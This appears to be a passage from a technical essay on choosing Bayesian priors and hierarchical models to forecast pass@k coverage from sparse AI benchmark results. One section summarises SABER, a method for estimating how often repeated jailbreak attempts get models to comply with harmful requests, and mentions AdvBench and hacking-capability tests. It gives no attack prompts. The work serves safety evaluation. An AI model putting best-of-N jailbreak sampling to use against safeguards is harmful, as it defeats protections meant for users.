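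Priors rarely cause this much disagreement in Bayesian statistics, because the data normally soon outweigh them. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior worth only two observations to predict how often an AI system will succeed on a new benchmark. After 31 results, the prior has just 6.1% of the weight, and changing its mean from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the prediction by less than 0.05. If we apply the same two priors to 100 straight failures, they differ by only 1.6 percentage points on the chance that the next attempt succeeds (0.002 versus 0.018). But they still differ widely on the chance of at least one success in the next 9,900 attempts (0.60 versus 0.9997).

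Putting the posterior mean into the pass@k formula gives the wrong answer, for the same reason that putting in a benchmark's average p does. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the posterior mean is about 0.001, and 9,900 attempts at that rate would almost certainly produce a success. Averaging pass@k over the posterior gives the correct probability of a success, which is 0.37.

Greg Burnham's experiment for Epoch AI gives a rough check on these priors. GPT-5 failed 32 times on each of ten FrontierMath problems, then failed 100 more times on each. With a separate uniform prior for each problem, a problem had only a 25% chance of staying unsolved through the further attempts, and the chance that all ten would was less than one in a million. The chance of all ten staying unsolved was a little under one in a thousand with the Jeffreys prior and about one in four with α = 0.1. Ten problems are too few to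 determine α, but this result makes the uniform prior hard to defend for problems of this kind.

### Flat priors on different scales

The standard candidates for a prior that contains no information are flat on different scales, so looking for such a prior does not avoid the choice of α. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains that the uniform prior is flat in p, the Jeffreys prior in the arcsine of 2p − 1, and the Haldane prior in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

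The choice of scale matters most near 0. The uniform prior puts 0.01% of its weight on values of p below 0.0001, and the Jeffreys prior puts 0.64% there. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) calls the uniform prior "quite informative" because it puts most of its weight on moderate values and practically ignores extreme ones. The Haldane prior expresses uncertainty about the order of magnitude of p. For small p, it gives the range between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand the same weight as the range between one in a million and one in ten million.

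The Haldane prior sets α = β = 0, which gives a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). Its appeal, as Kerman notes, is that the posterior mean equals the observed success rate. For a problem with one success in 100 attempts, the posterior has parameters 1 and 99 and a mean of 0.01. With no successes in b attempts, however, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)^(b − 1) / p, which has an infinite integral. The interval from 10^(−6) to 10^(−5) contributes about 2.3, as does the interval from 10^(−7) to 10^(−6) and every tenfold interval below it. An infinite total cannot be rescaled to 1, so the posterior is improper and gives no probabilities.

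According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys overlooked this difficulty when he recommended the equivalent prior for the rate of a Poisson process. That prior also fails when the count is zero.

Taking α very small instead of exactly 0 makes the posterior proper, but the chance of a success by attempt 10,000 then falls towards 0 along with α. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) examines the limit of a beta prior as both parameters shrink to 0 together. In one mathematical sense, the limit is the Haldane prior. In another, it has half its weight at exactly p = 0 and half at exactly p = 1, so a single failure would prove the problem impossible.

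A more natural fix is to keep the density proportional to 1/p but cut it off below some small value of p. This is the log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every factor of ten between the cutoff and 1. Its posterior is always proper, but the forecast depends on the cutoff. After 100 failures, the chance of a success by attempt 10,000 is about 0.53 with a cutoff of 10^(−6) and 0.11 with a cutoff of 10^(−20).

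Counting factors of ten gives nearly the same numbers. The 100 failures largely rule out values of p above 0.01. With a cutoff of 10^(−6), four factors of ten remain below 0.01. If p is in the top two, which hold half of the remaining weight, 10,000 attempts would probably produce at least one success. With a cutoff of 10^(−20), 18 factors of ten remain, and the top two hold about 0.11 of the weight.

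Sometimes the format of a problem suggests a lower cutoff for the success rate. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. But a model that strongly favors one wrong answer can do worse than guessing. The format of a long proof or program suggests no such cutoff, and 10^(−20) is no easier to justify than 10^(−6) or 10^(−100).

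Astronomers faced the same difficulty in choosing a prior when they estimated how often life begins on planets like the early Earth. Lineweaver and Davis had concluded with 95% confidence that the probability was above 13%, since life appeared here so quickly. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* objects that a uniform prior is inappropriate for such a calculation. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that the choice of prior dominated the result. With plausible uninformative priors, the evidence was consistent with an arbitrarily low probability, even though life had begun once. A problem with no successes provides even less evidence.

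"Uninformative" therefore has no single meaning near zero. A prior can be uniform in p, in its arcsine or in its order of magnitude, and each choice gives a different forecast. Kerman points out that when every attempt has failed, any reason to think p is above 0 must come from the prior.

### The debate over zero-numerator problems

Some statisticians nevertheless think there is a best default. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) considered the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*. Kerman reports that they criticised priors with a parameter below 1, especially one close to 0, for having too much influence on the posterior. For example, with α = β = 0.01, a single failed attempt would make an evaluator 87% confident that p is below one in a million, which is too much to conclude from one failure.

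Their 2009 paper adds that, among the common uninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three. After 100 failures, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/101, practically the same as the classical limit. Kerman's neutral prior gives about half that, a "rule of three halves". *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (Tuyl, 2017) extends the defence of the uniform prior to trials with more than two possible outcomes, again because rival priors handle zero counts badly.

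These arguments establish that a small α is a strong assumption, but not that α = 1 is a weak one. Agreement with the rule of three concerns the upper end of the plausible range for p, while a forecast at 10,000 attempts depends on values hundreds of times smaller. In the abstract of a 2016 talk in the University of Newcastle's *Statistics Seminar* series, Tuyl defends the uniform prior when there are zero counts, but adds that "things are different when relatively many zero counts are present" and promises a method that allows for parameters that are practically zero. The talk was about outcome categories that never occur, and a benchmark on which 40 of 100 problems have no successes seems similar.

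Researchers still propose other default priors. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, compared several uniform and reference priors for detectors that have recorded no events, and favoured a maximum-entropy prior instead.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that the analyst should base the prior on what is known about p rather than look for a default. They point out that a symmetric prior, such as the uniform or the Jeffreys, gives p a 50% chance of exceeding 0.5, which hardly anyone believes about a rare event. They also argue that if different schools of statistics recommend different "noninformative" priors that give very different answers, none of those answers can count as objective.

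Their main example is a contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before a medical scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). None of the 167 patients given a new agent had a reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on its risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start with a prior whose mean is the old agent's risk. Under this prior, there is a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution with α = 0.042 and β = 27.96 fits both judgements. Updating it on the 167 patients gives a posterior mean of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit.

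Using the old agent's record is reasonable, and an evaluator might similarly use an earlier model's results on the same problem. But the two judgements barely constrain the left tail, so its shape comes mostly from the choice of a beta distribution. With α = 0.042, the prior puts half its weight on rates below about 1.4 in a billion. A doctor who gave the two original judgements would probably not agree that the rate has an even chance of being that low.

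Kerman found that such judgements may not pick out a single prior. In a similar example based on 2 adverse events among 1,400 patients, two beta distributions fitted the same mean and 95th percentile, one with α = 0.042 and β = 29.38 and the other with α = 0.224 and β = 156.4. If an evaluator used them for the zero-success problem, the chance of a success by attempt 10,000 would be 0.17 with the first and 0.56 with the second. To forecast at large k, the evaluator needs a judgement about the lower end of p as well as the upper end, such as the probability that p is below one in a million.

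A decision may not require an exact prior. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking an expert only whether certain "borderline" or "equilibrium" priors are plausible. Similarly, an evaluator might pay for the extra 9,900 attempts only if they have at least an even chance of producing a success. The break-even value of α is then 0.15, and the evaluator only has to judge whether α is above or below it.

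### What counts as conservative

People often defend the rule of three and the uniform prior as conservative, which for a possible harm means preferring to overestimate its probability. Drug regulators take this approach. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as a regulatory requirement for side effects that did not occur in trials. It also notes the paradox that the rule can assign such a side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

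Overestimating one risk can make another option look safer than it is. The rule-of-three limit makes the new contrast agent appear twelve times as dangerous as the old one. Yet if the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. A hospital that compared the upper limit for the new agent with the known rate for the old one might reject a safer product out of caution.

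Winkler and colleagues had a personal reason to care about this. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the test had given no false positives so far. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 3/13,000, or 0.00023, on that rate. When they combined this bound with a prevalence of 1 in 250,000, they got a probability of 0.018 that Casey had the disorder, whereas a false-positive rate of 0 would have made the diagnosis certain.

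After consulting medical experts, they chose a prior with α = 1 and β = 999. The posterior mean was 1/14,000, which gave a probability of 0.053 that Casey was ill, almost three times the figure from the supposedly conservative limit. Using that limit had overestimated the false-positive rate and so underestimated the chance of illness. They advise putting all the available information into the prior, reporting the whole posterior distribution, and leaving caution to the decision itself. The posterior mean was the right summary for Casey because the question concerned a single test result. Predicting the number of false positives in many future tests requires the full distribution, they say, and so does predicting coverage at large k.

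The cautious choice of α depends on what counts as a success. A large α raises the forecast, which is cautious if a success is a harmful output but reckless if a success is a correct proof and the evaluator is deciding whether to pay for 9,900 more attempts. After 100 failures, the uniform prior gives a 99% chance of at least one correct proof in those further attempts, even if the model can't solve the problem at all.

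The same success can be both dangerous and useful. For example, an evaluator may test whether a model can break into a computer system and see 100 failures. A security team and a customer who wants to hire the model for defensive testing may both have to rely on that result. The security team worries about underestimating the model, while the customer worries about overestimating it and paying too much. No single prior can be cautious for both, but they could use the same forecast and weigh its errors differently. Because the forecast here depends heavily on α, a candid report also includes results for several values of α.

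### The uniform prior in Don't Pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k is too noisy to rank models reliably with few attempts, and proposes Bayes@N instead. Bayes@N starts with a uniform prior for each problem, updates it with N attempts, and averages the posterior means over the benchmark. When answers are either right or wrong, a problem with s successes gets an estimate of (s + 1)/(N + 2). The method also handles partial credit and gives each score a measure of uncertainty, so evaluators can avoid declaring a winner when two models are too close to separate.

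The test of Bayes@N used four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem, and measured how many attempts it took for the ranking of 11 models to settle into its final order. On the HMMT problems, Bayes@N needed about 44 attempts on average and the best version of pass@k about 70. On BrUMO the figures were 27 and 49. Part of this advantage comes from how the final order was defined. It ranked models by average accuracy over all 80 attempts, which Bayes@N estimates, while pass@8 measures something else. Still, Bayes@N is a sensible way to compare average accuracy at the observed number of attempts, and it takes little compute.

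None of this supports using the uniform prior to forecast coverage at large k. Hariri and colleagues prove that Bayes@N always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, because the prior adds the same amount to every problem's count for every model. A beta prior with α = 0.01 adds a smaller amount, but it is also the same for every problem and model, so the ranking doesn't change. A test based on rankings therefore can't distinguish α = 1 from α = 0.01. For a problem with 100 failures and no successes, however, the forecast chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 0.99 with α = 1 and 0.045 with α = 0.01.

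The uniform prior would also make such a forecast useless for ranking models. After 80 failures and no successes, it gives a problem a 99.2% chance of being solved by attempt 10,000, and it gives problems with successes a higher chance. Every model's predicted coverage would therefore be between 0.99 and 1, even if the model had never solved a problem.

Hariri and colleagues consider informative priors built from an earlier version of the model. In simulations, adding a few of the earlier model's results improved the ranking when the new model had made few attempts, while adding too many made it worse after more attempts. But the simulated problems had success probabilities drawn from beta distributions with a first parameter of at least 3, so practically none were near zero. The method also adds the earlier results to the uniform prior instead of replacing it. If the earlier model failed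 16 times on a problem, the new prior has α = 1 and β = 17. After 100 failures by the new model, the chance of a success by attempt 10,000 is still 98.8%, because failures from either model increase β but leave α at 1.

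## Estimating the prior from the other problems

The other 99 problems in the running example show how widely success probabilities vary on this benchmark, which helps the evaluator estimate p for a problem with no successes in 100 attempts. A hierarchical model uses this information by treating each problem's p as a draw from a common difficulty distribution. The evaluator fits that distribution's parameters to the counts from all the problems and uses the fitted distribution as the prior for each one. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes when the fit gives one best value for each parameter, and full Bayes when the parameters have a prior and posterior of their own.

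A case study from Stan, a Bayesian modeling software project, illustrates the idea with 18 baseball players. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, a rate of 0.40. The players' overall rate was about 0.27, and the hierarchical model lowered Clemente's estimate to 0.32. He hit 0.35 over the rest of the season. Max Alvis had seven hits in his first 45 at-bats, a rate of 0.16. The model raised his estimate to 0.22, and his later rate was 0.20. This pull towards the group's rate, called shrinkage, helps because the best and worst records over 45 at-bats are partly luck.

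### The beta-binomial fit

With a beta difficulty distribution, the probability that a randomly chosen problem shows s successes in b attempts is

P(s successes in b attempts) = C(b, s) × B(α + s, β + b − s) / B(α, β)

This is the beta-binomial distribution. An evaluator gets from the counts to a forecast as follows:

1. Record b and s for every problem.
2. Multiply the beta-binomial probabilities of all the counts together, and find the α and β that make the product largest.
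3. Update this fitted prior with each problem's own count to get that problem's posterior.
4. For each zero-success problem, compute the chance that the failures continue to attempt k, which is about (b/k)^α when b is much larger than β.
5. Count the problems already solved as solved, and add the expected number of new ones.

Suppose the fit to the running example gives α = 0.2 and β = 1. A zero-success problem then has a posterior mean of 0.002, a posterior median of 0.0002, and a 60% chance of a success by attempt 10,000. About 24 of the 40 zero-success problems are therefore expected to be solved by then, which brings coverage to 0.84. The prior hardly affects problems with successes, because it counts as only 1.2 attempts against 100 real ones. For a problem solved once, it moves the estimate of p from 0.010 to 0.012.

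Kazdan and colleagues instead average the pass@k formula over the fitted beta distribution. This gives a forecast for new problems from the same source and ignores which of the present problems the model has already solved. The two forecasts are close if the fitted distribution reproduces the observed share of zeros. Here it implies about 37 zeros, compared with the 40 observed, and their forecast is 0.85.

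Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues apply the same kind of prior to coding benchmarks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. Besides estimating coverage, they use the fitted prior to judge when more sampling is likely to help, and they warn that this judgement depends on how well the prior approximates the benchmark.

### Where the information about the tail comes from

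Dividing the beta-binomial probability of exactly one success by the probability of none leaves a simple expression:

P(one success) / P(no success) = α × b / (b + β − 1)

When b is much larger than β, this ratio is about α, the tail exponent. With b = 100 and β as large as 16, it is 13% below α. We can therefore roughly estimate α by dividing the number of problems solved exactly once by the number never solved. In the running example, these numbers are 8 and 40, so α ≈ 0.2.

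Even without assuming a beta distribution, the ratio is b times the hazard, the rate of new solutions per unsolved problem (0.002 at attempt 100). It is therefore the slope of the unsolved fraction at attempt b when both axes are logarithmic, and the counts give a noisy measurement of how fast that curve is falling at attempt 100. The beta distribution adds the assumption that the slope stays the same up to attempt 10,000.

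Ecologists face a similar task when they use the number of species seen exactly once to estimate how many new ones further sampling would find. *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing. One of its formulas treats all unseen species as equally rare. If the 40 zero-success problems in the running example are treated as the unseen species, this formula forecasts a coverage of 0.67 at 200 attempts and 1.00 at 10,000. A power law with α = 0.2 gives 0.65 and 0.84. *STADS* reports a rule of thumb of extrapolating no further than twice the sample size, and these forecasts suggest that the rule works because the assumption about the tail makes little difference up to that point.

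The estimate is based on only eight problems solved once. If the expected count were eight, the actual count would often be three higher or lower. The table keeps the number of problems with no successes at 40 and changes only the number solved once.

| Problems solved once | Estimate of α | Coverage at 10,000 | Attempts for an even chance on a zero-success problem | Attempts per problem for 95% coverage |
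|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.78 | 25,600 | 1.7 billion |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 3,200 | 3.3 million |
| 11 | 0.275 | 0.89 | 1,240 | 190,000 |

The coverage forecast varies by about five percentage points in either direction, which many evaluators could accept, but the highest budget for 95% coverage is nearly 9,000 times the lowest.

The full likelihood estimates α more precisely than the simple ratio because it also uses the higher counts. In the beta model, the expected number of problems solved twice is about (1 + α)/2 times the number solved once, and the expected number solved three times is about (2 + α)/3 times the number solved twice. With 40 problems with no successes and α = 0.2, the expected numbers of problems with one, two and three successes are 8, 4.8 and 3.5, close to the 8, 5 and 4 in the running example. Fitting α and β with the other 43 problems grouped as "four or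 more" gives α ≈ 0.21 and β ≈ 1.6. The standard error of α is about 0.05, compared with 0.08 for the simple ratio.

The easy problems can make the estimate more precise, but only through the assumed shape of the distribution. Fixing β at 1 lowers the estimate to 0.18 and halves the standard error. If the model solved many of the 43 easy problems on every attempt, the fit would need a β below 1. With β = 0.4, producing 40 zeros requires α ≈ 0.14, and the forecast at 10,000 falls to 0.79. This happens because a beta distribution has only two parameters, so its two ends can't vary independently. There is no obvious reason why a surplus of trivial problems should make the seemingly impossible ones harder. An evaluator who distrusts this link can group the easy problems together, as above.

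### Tests against larger samples

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this approach on attacks meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Their method, SABER, fits α and β by the beta-binomial likelihood. Its main version then discards β and starts from the unsolved fraction actually observed at attempt b:

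forecast coverage at k = 1 − (unsolved fraction at b) × (b/k)^α

They call this the anchored estimator. The beta distribution only has to describe what happens after attempt b, so a poor fit among the easy problems affects the forecast less. Steps 4 and 5 above give the same estimator when every problem has the same budget.

The data covered 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack method, target model and automated judge. Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per request in each combination, then used a sample of 100 to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. In the worst case, SABER forecast 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

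The plug-in estimate is a weak baseline because it predicts a success rate of zero for every request that has no successes yet, and a tenfold extrapolation is modest. Still, an average error under two points is good, and the beta distribution described the data reasonably well. It passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations, with fitted values of α from 0.15 to 1.44. For the combinations that failed, Feng and colleagues point to an excess of requests with observed success rates near 0 or 1.

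SABER's forecast was too low in nine combinations, too high in two and exact in one. Feng and colleagues list this bias toward low forecasts as an unsolved problem. One possible cause is that the unsolved fraction falls faster after attempt 100 than a power law with the fitted α would.

Turning the formula around gives the budget needed for a chosen coverage:

k = b × (unsolved fraction at b / target unsolved fraction)^(1/α)

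From 200 attempts per request, this predicted that 95% coverage would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good forecasts, but none of the targets lay beyond two and a half times the budget. The exponent 1/α does little harm over such a short distance, while in the running example it produces the spread from 190,000 to 1.7 billion. (A remark in the paper that a small α makes risk grow quickly with more attempts has the relation backwards. By its own formula, a small α means slow growth.)

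Kazdan and colleagues compared beta-binomial forecasts with those of two stronger methods, log-log regression and the binned estimator of Schaeffer and colleagues. They used three to six models on each of MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a collection of harmful requests). In the comparisons they show, the beta-binomial forecasts came closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. For some models, the mean squared error of these forecasts was less than a tenth that of the other two methods. Log-log regression often forecast coverage above 1, which is impossible, and the binned estimator consistently underestimated coverage at large k.

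The methods in this comparison differed in how they sampled as well as in their likelihoods. The beta-binomial method allocated its attempts adaptively, giving more to the hardest problems, while the other methods spread theirs evenly. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they could hardly isolate the benefit of adaptive sampling on the real data. The results therefore support using the beta-binomial likelihood and adaptive sampling together, but it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the likelihood alone.

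Neither set of tests reaches far into the left tail. Kazdan and colleagues note that 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to measure a success probability much below one in 10,000. Most of the targets were 1,000 attempts or fewer. A forecast for a million attempts would depend on a part of the distribution that these data sets barely cover.

### Uncertainty about α

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that error bars on pass@k for a whole benchmark call for a hierarchical Bayesian model, and finds it unclear how best to construct a classical interval. Feng and colleagues construct an approximate one by computing the usual interval for α, two standard errors either side of the estimate, and applying the anchored formula to its endpoints. In the running example, α = 0.21 with a standard error of 0.05, so its interval is about 0.11 to 0.31. This gives coverage between 0.75 and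 0.91 at 10,000 attempts per problem. The budget for 95% coverage ranges from under 100,000 attempts per problem to more than 10 billion.

That interval treats the observed unsolved fraction of 0.40 as exact, which is right for a forecast about these 100 problems. For a forecast about new problems from the same source, the 0.40 has its own standard error, also about 0.05.

More attempts at the same problems do little to narrow the interval, because each problem is a single draw from the difficulty distribution, however precisely we measure its p. Feng and colleagues simulated 159 problems with α = 0.4 and β = 4, and found that estimates of α from 50 attempts per problem were almost as precise as estimates from 1,000. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of problems, so halving the standard error takes four times as many problems.

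Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how easily an evaluator can overlook this. In one simulation with 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, treating the 400 results as independent gave the average success rate a standard error of 0.025. The correct standard error, which allows for variation between tasks, was 0.073.

If problems are easy to add, α is best estimated from many problems with few attempts at each. With 10,000 attempts in all, Feng and colleagues found that about ten attempts at each of 1,000 problems gave the most precise estimate. This result holds only if the difficulty distribution is a beta. Ten attempts hardly distinguish a p of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, so this design estimates α almost entirely from easier problems and relies on the beta distribution to extrapolate to the hardest ones. On the real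 data, the choice between more problems and more attempts per problem made little difference. With about 8,000 attempts in all, the mean error was 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each and 2.15 for 159 requests with 50 each.

Full Bayes puts a prior, called a hyperprior, on α and β and averages the forecast over their posterior. In the running example, averaging (b/k)^α over the uncertainty in α lowers the expected coverage at 10,000 attempts by only about half a percentage point. The coverage falls because low values of α raise the expected number of unsolved problems by more than equally likely high values reduce it.

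The difference is larger when few problems have been solved exactly once. Suppose a benchmark has 40 problems with no successes and none with exactly one. The simple ratio gives α = 0, which means that no further attempt on those 40 problems will ever succeed. That conclusion is too strong. Estimating α here has the same zero-numerator problem as estimating p, where 100 failures don't prove that p = 0. Full Bayes avoids α = 0, but the hyperprior then largely determines how far α is from 0.

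Hyperpriors from other fields can also accidentally exclude the correct parameter values. The hyperprior in the Stan case study requires α + β to be greater than 1. This was harmless for the baseball data. With 18 players the sum was poorly determined, but its 80% interval, about 25 to 211, was far above 1. Two of the 12 distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted, however, have a sum of about 0.6, which an evaluator using the baseball hyperprior could not have found.

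### Normal populations on the log-odds scale

The main alternative to the beta distribution is the logit-normal, which assumes that the log-odds of success follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This model is easier to extend. The Stan case study notes that effects for groups, or for measured features of each item, are simpler to add on the log-odds scale.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues) presents a framework and software for analyzing AI evaluations with multilevel generalized linear models, in which normally distributed effects are standard. It is intended for small nested data sets, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. When results are marked success or failure, these models usually work with log-odds, and normally distributed effects then imply that success rates follow a logit-normal distribution across the population.

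Near p = 0, the logit-normal density is proportional to

(1/p) × exp(−(ln p − μ)² / (2σ²))

The squared logarithm in the logit-normal density makes it fall faster than any power of p as p approaches zero. Under a beta distribution with α = 0.2, the share of problems below a small threshold is multiplied by 0.63 each time the threshold falls tenfold. Under a logit-normal, each tenfold step removes a larger proportion than the last. As attempts accumulate, the log-log slope of the unsolved fraction therefore steepens under the logit-normal but keeps a magnitude of α under the beta.

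A logit-normal distribution can match the running example just as well. With a median p of about 0.02 and σ of about 4.7, it expects 40 zeros and 8 single successes, followed by about 4 problems solved twice and 3 solved three times. The real counts are 5 and 4, which is no basis for preferring the beta. The forecasts start close together and then separate:

| Target k | Coverage with a beta, α = 0.2 | Coverage with a logit-normal |
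|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Reaching 95% coverage takes 3.3 million attempts per problem under the beta and about 80,000 under the logit-normal. Luettgau and colleagues include formal model comparison in their framework, but data from 100 attempts would barely help it choose between these two models, because they predict nearly the same results over that range. SABER's forecasts tend to be too low, which would fit a slope that steepens, as the logit-normal's does. This is weak evidence for the logit-normal, since an underestimate of α would have the same effect.

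More attempts at a fixed set of problems would reveal the discrepancy but would not correct the beta forecast. Kazdan and colleagues show that with more attempts, their estimates converge to the beta distribution that best matches the true success probabilities. If even that distribution is a poor match, the forecast can still be wrong.

In the baseball data, the logit-normal model also shrank the players' estimates more, to a range of 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.22 to 0.32 for the beta. The two models had different hyperpriors, so the difference may not be due only to the shape of the population. The case study's hyperprior for σ gives values of 4.7 or more a probability of about three in a million. Benchmark problems differ far more than baseball players do, so the same hyperprior on a benchmark would make the problems look much more alike than they are.

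### Problems that do not belong together

Fitting one distribution to all the problems assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that, apart from the counts, the evaluator has no reason to expect one problem to be harder than another. Milletarì and Kundu call the common population a modeling assumption that the construction of a benchmark doesn't guarantee. They say that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. For instance, if the eight single successes came from variants of the same two puzzles, they would count as closer to two observations than eight.

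A mixed benchmark shows what can go wrong. Suppose that half the problems in the running example are textbook exercises and half are research problems, and that the low counts divide like this:

| Group | Never solved | Solved once | Estimate of α | Expected unsolved at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 exercises | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 50 research problems | 35 | 3 | 0.086 | 23.6 |
| All 100 together | 40 | 8 | 0.2 | 15.9 |

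Fitting the groups separately lowers the forecast coverage from 0.84 to 0.76, which leaves about 24 problems unsolved. The forecast chance of solving a single research problem by attempt 10,000 falls further, from 60% to 33%. Fitting the groups together gave higher forecasts because shrinkage pulled the research problems' estimated success rates towards those of largely unrelated exercises.

With the simple ratio, pooling groups that differ always makes the forecast coverage too high. This is because the pooled ratio is the average of the groups' ratios, weighted by their numbers of zeros, and (b/k)^α is a convex function of α. In effect, the forecast uses single successes on the exercises to predict successes on research problems that have had none.

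But splitting a benchmark has drawbacks. The estimate for the research problems rests on three single successes, and a group with no successes would get α = 0. Chance differences between groups also lower the forecast just as real ones do, so an evaluator who tries enough groupings can make almost any benchmark look harder. Adding a level to the hierarchy limits both problems. Each group gets its own parameters, but these are drawn from a common distribution, which shrinks the estimates for small groups towards those for the rest. Milletarì and Kundu nest attempts within tasks and tasks within scenarios in this way, but they use the levels to calculate uncertainty, not to forecast the tail.

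Their results also show that grouping by average difficulty alone can mislead. They tested a model on five business scenarios, each with about 100 tasks, before and after fine-tuning. Retail had the highest average success rate before fine-tuning, 0.64, but it also had 10 tasks out of 98 that neither version ever solved. Banking support had a lower average, 0.48, but only one such task out of 104. A forecaster who assumed that a higher average meant a thinner left tail would have ranked these two scenarios in the wrong order.

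Where problems don't fall into groups, the evaluator can use difficulty covariates, which are measured features that predict success, such as the length of a reference solution or an earlier model's success rate on the same problem. In a logit-normal model, the mean μ can depend on these features, so that each problem's estimated success rate shrinks towards those of similar problems instead of towards the average for the whole benchmark. The banking and retail figures suggest letting the spread σ vary too, since sets of problems with similar averages can have very different tails.

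A single unusually hard problem is more difficult to handle. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark on which one problem had p = 0.0001 and all the others had p between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose such a benchmark has 100 problems, each attempted 100 times. A beta distribution fitted to the results has an α of around 7, because nearly all the problems are moderately easy. After 100 failures on the hard problem, the fitted prior implies a chance of roughly one in a million that it will still be unsolved after attempt 1,000, when the true chance is 91%. This error changes the benchmark's predicted coverage by only about one percentage point, so it would be hard to detect by scoring coverage. But it would badly mislead an evaluator who cares about that problem because it stands for a dangerous capability or an open conjecture.

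If some feature marks the problem as different, using it as a covariate can reduce the other problems' influence on the estimate. Otherwise the evaluator needs more attempts at the problem itself. The adaptive rule that Kazdan and colleagues use allocates those attempts automatically, and it did much better than an equal split in this simulation. It would help little in the running example, where 40 problems would share the extra attempts.

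## Separating impossible problems from hard ones

A beta distribution puts no weight on exactly p = 0, so any forecast based on one implies that the model eventually solves every problem. But some of the 40 zero-success problems in the running example may be impossible for the model, for instance because a test is broken. An evaluator can allow for this by adding a separate share of impossible problems to the difficulty distribution, a method statisticians call zero inflation.

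### A beta distribution with a lump at zero

In the zero-inflated model, a share π of the problems has p = 0, and the other problems draw their p from a beta distribution. A problem can then show no successes because it is impossible, or because it is possible but every attempt happened to fail:

P(no success in b attempts) = π + (1 − π) × B(α, β + b) / B(α, β)

Statisticians call the impossible cases structural zeros and the unlucky ones sampling zeros. A spike of zeros usually contains both, as in the simulated counts in *Bayesian nonparametric models for zero-inflated count-compositional data using ensembles of regression trees* (2026). A problem with at least one success must be possible, so the likelihood of its count is (1 − π) times the beta-binomial probability. The evaluator multiplies the likelihoods for all the problems and looks for the values of π, α and β that maximize the product.

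Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a particular zero-success problem is impossible:

P(p = 0, given no success in b attempts) = π / [π + (1 − π) × B(α, β + b) / B(α, β)]

The forecast for the whole benchmark also changes:

coverage at k = (1 − π) × [1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)]

As k grows, B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) shrinks to zero and coverage approaches 1 − π, the coverage ceiling. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that, for any difficulty distribution, coverage approaches one minus the share of problems with p exactly 0.

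In the running example, a model with π = 0.2, α = 0.4 and β = 3.5 gives expected counts of 40 problems with no successes (20 of them impossible), 7.8 with one success, 5.3 with two and 4.2 with three. The observed counts are 40, 8, 5 and 4. A plain beta with α = 0.2 fits about as well, and the counts cannot distinguish the two models because a larger π can be offset by a larger α. Their forecasts differ more as k grows.

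| Attempts per problem | Coverage, plain beta | Coverage, zero-inflated beta | Chance that a problem still unsolved is impossible (zero-inflated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Under the plain beta, reaching 95% coverage takes 3.3 million attempts per problem. Under the zero-inflated model, no budget is enough.

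With zero inflation, a long run of failures also lowers the predicted chance of a later success. Under the plain beta with α = 0.2, the chance of a success while the number of attempts grows another hundredfold stays at 60% as failures accumulate. In the zero-inflated model it is 42% after 100 failures and 12% after 10,000, because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is impossible.

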